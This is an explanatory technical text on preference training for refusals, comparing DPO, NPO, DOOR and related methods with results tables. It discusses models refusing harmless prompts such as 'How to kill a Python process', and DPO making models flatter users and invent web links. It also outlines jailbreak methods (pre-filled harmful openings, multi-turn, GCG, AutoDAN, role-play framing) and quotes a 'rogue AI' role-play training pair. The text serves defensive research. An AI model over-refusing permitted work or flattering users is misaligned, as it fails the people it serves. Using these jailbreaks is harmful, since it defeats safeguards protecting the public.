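Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, used this method for its open model OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Instruct DPO, a preference set that starts with delta-learning pairs and adds pairs judged by a GPT model and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The developers had observed that preference data often make models too wordy, so they took steps to reduce the length bias. Labeling responses by the size of the model that wrote them removes the need for a judge, but the training signal then includes any consistent difference in length between the two models' responses as well as the difference in quality.

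### Human-written and self-generated refusals

Refusals raise the same problem, because a refusal written by a person differs from a model's answer in style as well as substance. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. One used a human-written refusal as the chosen response and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. The other used a system prompt to make the model write the refusal itself.

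Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of existing abilities. Li and colleagues report neither problem with the self-generated refusals, which they used in the final model. They attribute the problems to the human wording, which was very improbable under the model, so training had to push the model towards unfamiliar text. This is consistent with the softmax gradient, which is largest for improbable tokens. A self-generated refusal also keeps the model's usual vocabulary and tone, so the decision to refuse makes up more of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

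The report gives no refusal rates or forgetting scores for the two schemes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Unfamiliar wording cannot fully explain the effect. CLAIR's chosen responses were also improbable under the starting model, yet they produced the best result with APO-zero. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, pairs from other models worked better than pairs sampled from the model itself. Many of the self-sampled pairs contained two refusals. Self-generated text is useful when the system prompt produces a clear refusal to contrast with a compliant answer.

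### Shortcuts under different training methods

Contrasting two responses can cancel an irrelevant trait that they share, but it reinforces one that usually accompanies the chosen response. It is therefore unclear in advance whether training on pairs protects a model from shortcuts better than SFT does. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and the original form of KTO, which learns from unpaired answers labelled good or bad. They built synthetic tasks in mathematics, constrained instruction-following and answering questions from documents, with spurious correlations at levels of 10 and 90 per cent.

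More spurious data often, but not always, made the models worse. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context. Developers cannot rely on the choice of method to remove shortcuts, so they need to look for them in the data.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its pairs

A model's activations can help locate the harmful pairs among hundreds of thousands, too many for anyone to read closely. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, another Ai2 model. After DPO, it still refused most harmful requests, but when a request also contained a harmless instruction such as a word limit, it gave a harmful response 7.6 per cent of the time, which it had almost never done before DPO.

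Researchers ran both responses of each of the 378,341 training pairs through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the average activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. They calculated the same kind of difference between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that triggered the harmful behaviour. They then identified the training pairs whose differences pointed most nearly in the same direction as this one as possible causes of the behaviour. Many of these pairs were harmful requests for which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The labels had been assigned automatically, with GPT-4o grading answers from 20 models and the highest-scoring answer becoming the chosen response.

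Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the DPO training after removing 30,000 pairs or swapping their labels. Random selections of the same size served as a control.

| Change to the data | Harmful responses | GSM8K | IFEval | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| Random pairs removed | 6.7% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| Suspect pairs removed | 2.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
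| Random labels swapped | 5.0% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| Suspect labels swapped | 1.7% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Removing the suspect pairs cut harmful responses by more than half without measurable harm to mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping their labels reduced harmful responses further but lowered the GSM8K score by about four points. Random swaps lowered it by the same amount, so the drop probably comes from reversing 8 per cent of the data, much of it correctly labelled, and not from refusing more harmful requests. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in all four runs, by 2.0 to 4.4 points, with an uncertainty of about two points in each score. Random changes raised them almost as much as targeted ones, so the choice of pairs was probably not the main cause.

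In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the chosen and rejected responses in Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs, and grouped pairs with similar subjects. They predicted that features more active in the chosen responses would become more common after DPO. These predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes for broad features (R² = 0.9), and 58 per cent for features tied to particular kinds of prompt.

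The analysis found pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. One, quoted in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find someone selling an unnamed substance. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests than before, though they also refused fewer harmless ones. (The largest of them trained on Tülu 3's pairs instead of Dolci.)

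Bhalla and colleagues tried removing the pairs, steering the model's activations during training, and reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts a score s for the unwanted trait, multiplied by a strength λ, from the reward that the model learns. In DPO, this amounts to changing the weight on each pair to

$$\beta\,\sigma\left(-\beta h - \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

Suppose s measures compliance with harmful requests. If a pair is mislabelled, so that the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, and λ(s+ − s−) = 3, the sigmoid starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5 and the pair has little effect. If the same pair is labelled correctly, λ(s+ − s−) = −3 and the sigmoid starts at 0.95. The method therefore reduces the effect of faulty pairs and increases the effect of good ones, whereas filtering can only remove pairs.

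Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability, and λ controlled the balance between ability and refusals. Activation steering worked less well, and prompting for the unwanted behaviour during training gave no consistent benefit.

Narrower behaviours were harder to remove. DPO on Dolci also made the model flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, invent web links on sensitive subjects, and write questionable fan fiction, including a cluster of stories in which flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The best intervention reduced these behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Traits that occur together were also hard to separate. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text,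 usually made other kinds less common too.

Some of these behaviours began before the preference stage. Filtering the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the increase, and Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that many broad behaviours returned during SFT on OLMo 3 even when the training data covered only coding or reasoning. It tentatively suggests that training shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that brings those behaviours with it. Filtering worked much better for refusal, the main exception, so the success in tracing harmful compliance may not extend to other traits.

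## Training a model to refuse harmful requests

In refusal training, the chosen response declines a harmful request and the rejected response complies with it. Most preference training only has to make the model favour the better response, such as the better of two summaries, but here the developer wants the model to refuse practically every time, however the user words the request. DPO may not suit this goal because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses.

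### Relative and absolute goals

A model can become far less likely to write one particular scam message, relative to one particular refusal, and still write a different scam message, because a training pair contains only two of the enormous number of texts the model could write. If the model could write only those two, raising the odds of the refusal would also raise the refusal rate, and odds of 999 to 1 would mean a refusal rate of 99.9 per cent.

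Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make two related criticisms of DPO. First, DPO's weight fades. With their value of β = 0.5, the sigmoid in the weight drops from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at h = 10. DPO then does little more to make the refusal likely, even if the refusal is still rare. They describe DPO as stopping at this point, although it only slows down. Second, a step that separates the pair may also raise the probability of a third response, and DPO has no term to prevent this. Their analysis shows that this can happen but not how often. It happened in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where most pairs consisted of two refusals and DPO made models refuse less.

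The relative objective had more mixed results in a study of refusals in Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), SFT followed by DPO produced a model that refused every harmful prompt in the test and only 11 per cent of the harmless ones, fewer than after SFT alone. However, 94 to 95 per cent of its refusals were of low quality. After SFT alone, 32 or 45 per cent of the responses to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, depending on the training data. According to the paper, this is because DPO's loss contains no incentive to write fluent Hausa. The contrast between refusing and complying was apparently enough to teach the model when to refuse, but it did not preserve the wording that SFT had taught, which the refusal rate does not measure.

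DPO can also weaken refusals when its pairs are about something else, because a relative loss preserves a behaviour only as far as the pairs distinguish it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that had learned to refuse through SFT then went through DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points overall in one version of the model, and by 6.8 points in another whose pretraining included safety-related text near the end. The drop was small on the AdvBench prompts (1.6 and 1.0 points) and largest on the harmful half of XSTest (15.5 and 11.7 points).

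### Negative preference optimisation

Zhao and colleagues' alternative is dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), which trains on the refusal and the harmful answer through separate terms. The term for the harmful answer comes from machine unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it by taking DPO's loss and leaving out the chosen response. If r is the probability of the rejected response relative to the reference model, the loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is

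$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The reference probability is a constant, so the gradient of r<sup>β</sup> is βr<sup>β</sup>∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(y− | x). A gradient step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

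In the general form, a = 0 and b = 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>). At the start of training, r and b are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. The coefficient b then shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely.

| r | b with β = 0.1 | b with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

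If training on other examples makes the harmful answer more likely than before, r exceeds 1 and b rises towards 2. As β approaches zero, b approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The shrinking coefficient matters most in long runs. If the step size is set so that gradient ascent lowers the rejected response's log-probability by 1 at every step, and the size of the underlying gradient stays the same, gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by 1,000 after 1,000 steps. Under the same assumptions, NPO lowers it by an amount u that grows by about 2e<sup>−βu</sup> per step once u is large, so u is roughly log(2βt)/β after t steps. With β = 0.5, u is about 9 after 100 steps and 14 after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simpler model, NPO moves away from its starting point exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

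The TOFU benchmark requires a model to forget some of the biographies of 200 invented authors. In tests on it, gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting but then reduced the model's output to gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO) was more stable and produced more sensible answers. NPO combined with ordinary training on the biographies to be kept was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget at least half of the data.

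NPO measures progress only against the reference model. *Simplicity Prevails*, a later paper on unlearning, criticises this for distributing the training effort badly among examples of different difficulty and for giving weights that have little effect early in training. These problems arise because b is 1 at the first step for every harmful answer, including those that the model would almost never have written. A chat model that has already had some safety training assigns many harmful answers a very low probability, and lowering it further does the most harm to other responses because of the squeezing effect.

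### The DOOR loss

DOOR adds NPO to SFT on the refusal:

$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,\, y^-_{<k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The coefficients are a = 1 and b = 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>). The push toward the refusal is constant however far apart the two responses are, while the push against the harmful answer fades on its own, leaving only SFT on the refusal. The loss uses a reference model only for the harmful answer.

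The other new element is the context y−<sub><k</sub>, which contains the first few tokens of the harmful answer. DOOR places a randomly chosen number of these tokens before the refusal and still trains the model to refuse. For the grandmother request, the input might be the user's message followed by "Hi Gran, it's", with the refusal as the target. Zhao and colleagues call this robust refusal training. They use it because many attacks work by getting a harmful answer started, which the model then continues.

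Training the model to refuse even after the rejected response has begun addresses the earlier problem of the negative gradient acting alone once the two responses have diverged. Suppose that after "Hi" the model gives "Gran" a probability of 0.6, "Grandma" 0.3 and "Sorry", the first word of the refusal, 0.001. If the logits can be adjusted freely, one step of size 1 against "Gran" raises "Grandma" to 0.44 and leaves "Sorry" at about 0.001. If the refusal is also a target in this context, with equal coefficients, the same step raises "Sorry" to 0.004. "Grandma" still gains probability at first, because its logit stays the same while "Gran" loses probability. Once b, the coefficient on the rejected response, falls below a, the coefficient on the refusal, the update also lowers the logit of "Grandma".

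The size of that last effect depends on the residual on all other responses, which is −(a − b)p in the general form. Here

$$a - b = \frac{1 - r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

This residual is zero at the start of training. With β = 0.5, it is 0.52 when r is 0.1 and 0.82 when r is 0.01. Zhao and colleagues present it as a second advantage over DPO, since it lowers the logits of responses that appear in no pair and may help against unfamiliar attacks. But the gradient in their paper omits constant factors, including the 2 in front of the NPO term, which halves b and makes the residual appear to start at one half. Under their stated loss, DOOR initially treats other responses as an equal contrast would, and the advantage appears only as the model unlearns the harmful answer. The derivation also ignores the harmful opening and treats each response as a single choice.

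### Retain data

The full objective mixes DOOR with SFT on retain data:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{DOOR}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

With α = 0.2, the coefficients in the general form start at a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and c = 0.8. Most of the weight therefore goes to the retain data (c), which is meant to keep the model as it was.

Training on refusals alone can make a model refuse harmless prompts too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used SFT to train five models only on refusals. Their refusal rate on harmful prompts stopped rising within a few steps, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts kept increasing. Three of the models refused more than 80 per cent of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two did so by step 30. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied this kind of training to six models, separately for each of five categories of harm, using about 700 examples each time.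 The 30 resulting models refused 93 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and between 18.6 and 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. Neither experiment used a negative gradient, so training only towards refusal is enough to cause over-refusal.

Adding harmless examples reduces refusals of harmless prompts, but the right proportion differs between models. In the Arabic study, raising their share from 70 to 95 per cent cut one model's refusals of harmless prompts from 28.1 to 17.7 per cent, while its refusals of harmful ones fell only from 94.7 to 92.4 per cent. Another model, with the 95 per cent mixture, refused just 8.6 per cent of harmless prompts but only 79.0 per cent of harmful ones. With the 70 per cent mixture, the first model's refusals of harmless prompts also fell during training, from 39.9 per cent at step 50 to 19.5 per cent at step 200, while its refusals of harmful prompts stayed above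 92 per cent.

### Token weights in W-DOOR

Most words in a refusal are ordinary politeness that could appear in any answer. The words that matter most are those where the model turns away from the request, such as "Sorry" or "cannot". The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the gradient of each refusal token by

$$w_t = \exp\left(\frac{\log q_t - \log p_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here p<sub>t</sub> is the token's probability under the reference model, and q<sub>t</sub> is its probability under an ideally safe model. No such model exists, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model already trained on preferences, for example with DPO, as a guide. A token that is more likely under the guide than under the reference model gets a weight above 1. The temperature τ keeps the weights within a narrow range. With τ = 5, as in the main results, a token gets a weight of 2 if it is 32 times as likely under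 the guide as under the reference model, and a weight of 0.5 if it is 1/32 as likely.

In the loss as printed, W-DOOR also computes the NPO term one token at a time, whereas DOOR uses the probability of the whole harmful answer. This difference could matter as much as the weights. If training makes every token of a 100-token harmful answer 10 per cent less likely, r for the whole answer is about 0.00003, and with β = 0.5, DOOR's b falls to 0.01. For a single token, r is 0.9 and b is still 0.97. W-DOOR therefore keeps pushing down the later parts of a harmful answer long after DOOR has nearly stopped. Because the two methods differ in both the weights and the per-token NPO term, comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributes.

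### What the DOOR experiments found

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001. The harmful requests came from the public sets SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and the retain data came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They compared DOOR with DPO and with SFT that included the same training on harmful openings. For Llama, they also tested two published models that other researchers had hardened against attacks. One used representation rerouting (RR), which changes a model's internal activations on harmful text, and the other used tampering attack resistance (TAR), which aims to stop later fine-tuning from removing safeguards.

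The tests cover four kinds of attack. The first spreads a harmful request over several turns, and the second pre-fills the beginning of a harmful answer. The other two, GCG and AutoDAN, search automatically for text that makes a model comply. The four middle columns give the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better.

| Llama-3-8B | Multi-turn | Pre-filled | GCG | AutoDAN | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
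|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.577 | 0.409 |
| RR | 0.213 | 0.338 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.574 | 0.404 |
| TAR | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.359 | 0.578 | 0.522 | 0.302 |
| SFT | 0.511 | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.564 | 0.396 |
| DPO | 0.521 | 0.210 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.564 | 0.456 |
| DOOR | 0.489 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.565 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.447 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.573 | 0.440 |

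| Gemma-2-2B | Multi-turn | Pre-filled | GCG | AutoDAN | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.346 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.536 | 0.422 |
| SFT | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.156 | 0.020 | 0.513 | 0.400 |
| DPO | 0.446 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 0.048 | 0.478 | 0.438 |
| DOOR | 0.525 | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.347 | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.020 | 0.507 | 0.440 |

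DOOR clearly beats DPO on pre-filled openings, but SFT alone achieves most of the improvement. On Llama, the attack success rate is 0.210 with DPO, 0.071 with SFT and 0.055 with DOOR, so SFT accounts for nine-tenths of the reduction. On Gemma, it accounts for nearly all of it. The negative gradient's effect is clearer in the GCG column, where SFT does slightly worse than DPO on both models and DOOR lowers the success rate by about 0.05 relative to SFT. Training on refusals seems to be what stops a model from continuing a harmful answer, and the negative gradient adds some protection against attacks found by automated search.

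When the context contained a harmful opening from the training data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens relative to the original model, while the SFT-based methods raised it considerably. DPO's decrease is likelihood displacement, and it occurs where the developer wants a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model's next-token distributions. DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few positions of the answer, while SFT with harmful openings changed later positions too.

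The same finding affects W-DOOR, which may use a DPO-trained model as its guide. If that guide makes the average refusal token less likely, the typical weight w<sub>t</sub> is below 1. W-DOOR would then put slightly less weight than DOOR on most of the refusal and concentrate on a few tokens at turning points. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute W-DOOR's extra robustness to its lower emphasis on unimportant words, some of which also occur in harmful answers. The token-by-token NPO term is another possible reason, and separating the two would require runs that change one thing at a time.

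Multi-turn attacks remained hard to stop. On Llama, they succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time before training and 44.7 per cent with W-DOOR. All the Llama rates match whole numbers out of 94 conversations, and if the test was that small, the difference could be due to chance. The fall on Gemma, from 55.4 to 34.7 per cent, is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal data did not prepare the models for long conversations. RR did much better on these attacks and on both automated searches, but much worse on pre-filled openings. It was a ready-made model, so the comparison does not control for training data.

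The figures in the XSTest column match refusal rates for the full set of 450 prompts, 200 of which are harmful, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as refusal rates for harmless prompts. A rate of 0.409, for example, is 184 out of 450, but no count out of the 250 harmless prompts produces it; the nearest rates are 0.408 and 0.412. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would score 0.444. The difference between DPO's 0.456 and W-DOOR's 0.440 could therefore come from correct refusals, mistaken ones, or both. The reported decline in over-refusal during training is uncertain for the same reason.

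HellaSwag is the only test of general ability in these results. Llama lost less than half a point on it under W-DOOR and Gemma lost about three, compared with almost six for Gemma under DPO. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first epoch, and most methods reached their best balance of robustness and ability within three. DPO lost more ability than the others with further training, so comparing the methods after a fixed 10 epochs puts it at a disadvantage. The comparison also omits DPO with an anchor, which would add the absolute push towards refusal that plain DPO lacks. There is good evidence that this push helps, but much weaker evidence that DOOR is the best way to provide it, particularly as neither model has more than 8 billion parameters.

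### SFT, ORPO and reasoning in three model families

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method also changes how a model produces a refusal internally. "Shallow" refers to safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as DPO did in the measurements above. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with plain SFT, ORPO, and reasoning-augmented SFT, which trains the model to write out why a request is safe or harmful before it answers.

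The table shows the success rate of attacks on two sets of harmful prompts, the refusal rate on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. The MMLU figures come from the unmodified runs of a later experiment, and are given as a range where there were several runs.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
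| Llama, pretrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% | – |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemma, pretrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% | – |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 52.5–55.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 45.0–48.0% |
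| Qwen, pretrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on both sets for every model, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error for Qwen. A summary in the paper's appendix contradicts these figures by ranking reasoning SFT first. ORPO also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT. Reasoning SFT refused even fewer on Gemma and Qwen, with almost none on Gemma, but it gave little protection against WildJailbreak.

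The large difference on Gemma, between 44.2 and 3.4 per cent, probably owes more to ORPO's training data than to the negative gradient from the rejected responses. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched across methods, but the two SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs, all from the safety set. That is nearly three times as many safety examples. ORPO also gave the contrast little weight, with λ = 0.1, a setting that did not make the rejected responses less likely in Hong and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B. Running SFT on ORPO's chosen responses would show how much the rejected responses contributed.

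For each model, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three families, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning SFT. One might have expected ORPO's direction to differ more from SFT's if ORPO worked in a fundamentally different way from imitation. In Llama and Qwen, the separation of refusal activity peaked in the middle to later layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the layers after reasoning SFT.

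They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to see which components affected whether the model refused. In Llama, a single attention head had the strongest effect after SFT, while the effects after ORPO were spread more widely across other components. In Gemma, the effects were spread evenly after both methods. In Qwen, attention heads played a minor role regardless of training. The original architecture therefore accounts for much of the difference in how concentrated the mechanism is.

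These patterns partly matched the models' weaknesses. Llama and Gemma after SFT were most vulnerable to harmful requests in a misleading framing, such as a role-play, whereas Qwen resisted those better but was weaker against requests in encoded text. Nguyen and colleagues used only 60 prompts for each type of attack and call these results preliminary. The match doesn't show that the internal structure caused the weaknesses.

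A further experiment tested whether developers could strengthen refusals after training by shifting activations along the refusal direction. On Gemma with reasoning SFT, the shift lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0 to 17.2 per cent and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. On Qwen with SFT, it lowered the success rate from 32.8 to 5.6 per cent, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0 to 30.0 per cent. On Llama with SFT, even a small shift lowered MMLU accuracy from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent, and doubling the shift lowered it to zero.

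Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods has all three desirable properties: a refusal mechanism spread over many components, safety that can increase without reducing ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small local changes. They call this a trilemma, which suggests that the trade-off is necessary. Results from nine fine-tuned models can't show that it is, and the study did not test preference training combined with written reasoning.

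The drawbacks of the three methods are also only roughly known. Reasoning SFT makes answers longer, because the model often writes out its reasoning even for harmless questions, but the paper does not measure by how much. Without MMLU scores for the pretrained models, readers can't tell from the table how much ability the training removed. Two runs of the same unmodified Qwen model differed by 7.5 points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Nguyen and colleagues also ran one Gemma model twice on 256 harmless prompts with the same settings, and 18 of its answers changed from refusal to compliance.

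## Refusals of harmless requests

Training a model to refuse requests for help with killing often makes it also refuse harmless requests that share their alarming wording, such as "How to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The Arabic and *C-ΔΘ* experiments showed that this happens even without a negative gradient. The likely cause is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's answers to similar prompts.

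### How refusals spread between prompts

Let x<sub>h</sub> be a harmful prompt, x′ the Python question and y<sub>r</sub> a refusal that would fit either. One SFT step of size η on the refusal of x<sub>h</sub> changes the log-probability of the same refusal of x′ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h)\rangle$$

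The same kind of inner product explained likelihood displacement, but there it was between the gradients for two answers to one prompt, and here it is between the gradients for two prompts. If the gradients point the same way, learning to refuse the harmful request also makes the model more likely to refuse the Python question, but if they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on that question.

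A more likely refusal does no harm while the helpful answer y<sub>a</sub> remains much more likely. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, therefore look at the gap between the two log-probabilities, which changes by about

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x') - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_a \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h)\rangle$$

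Suppose all three gradients have length one, and the harmful prompt's gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the refusal gradient on the Python question and 0.2 with the helpful one. Each step then moves the gap by 0.4η towards refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found this imbalance for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They also found that the gradients of different harmful prompts are similar and lie mostly in a few directions, possibly because refusals repeat the same phrases. The steps from many harmful examples therefore reinforce each other.

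Much of the similarity between prompts seems to come from single words. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused it, mostly because of the words "dangerous" and "explode". When the researchers replaced these words with "bold" and "burst", the model complied.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues tracked the similarity throughout training. They applied Ren and Sutherland's analysis of learning dynamics, which also describes the squeezing effect, to the first token of the answer. Their measure compares how much training on one prompt can change the logits for a second prompt with how much training on the second prompt itself would change them. The similarity between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high. The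 measure gives the size of the influence but not its direction, so it cannot show by itself that refusals will spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' comparison of the refusal and helpful gradients shows the direction.

The training results are consistent with this account. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. On five sets of harmful prompts, more than 90 per cent of responses from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were safe, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also rose past 20 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the test. Llama refused 21 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 41 per cent of those in OR-Bench, but only 6 per cent of those in CoCoNot.

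Refusals also became more likely on ordinary prompts. Early in the training of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the estimated probability of a refusal rose to about 10 per cent even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The estimate adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases. Because some of these phrases begin with others on the list, it counts some refusals twice, so the rise is more informative than the level.

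### Separating the prompts before safety training

If refusals spread because gradients are similar, making the gradients less similar should limit the spread. Lu and colleagues do this by adding a stage called discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR) before safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. A contrastive loss compares the model's activations on these prompts at a middle layer.

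This stage uses Circle loss, which pulls two prompts from the same group together if their cosine similarity is below 0.75 and pushes two prompts from different groups apart if it is above 0.25. The push is stronger the further the similarity is above the threshold. For example, a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike get a weight of 0.65 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. The layers after the middle one stay frozen, and the stage takes less than a minute. Safety training then proceeds as before.

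DCR contrasts prompts rather than responses, so it is contrastive learning, not a contrastive-gradient method. It changes how broadly training on a later refusal example affects the model's responses to other prompts.

Lu and colleagues' proof that separating the activations also reduces the gradient similarity contains an invalid step. They show that the product of two gradient sizes is at most the average of their squares, and that this average is at least the similarity of the activations. These bounds do not imply their conclusion that the product is at most the similarity. Their measurements are better evidence, since the gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after DCR. However, the 25 look-alikes measured came from XSTest, and the contrastive training had used all of XSTest's harmless prompts.

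The table compares DCR with ordinary safety training, and with a version that adds the XSTest prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the SFT data. The first five columns of figures give the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered. OKTest and PHTest are two more sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU |
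|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 73 | 88 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, look-alikes added | 75 | 90 | 69 | 76 | 75 | 77 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DCR first | 98 | 98 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 81 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66 | 87 | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, look-alikes added | 74 | 89 | 53 | 85 | 83 | 95 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DCR first | 93 | 96 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 70 |
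| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 79 | 94 | 59 | 89 | 85 | 93 | 61 |
| Llama-3-8B, look-alikes added | 84 | 96 | 59 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B, DCR first | 93 | 99 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 59 |

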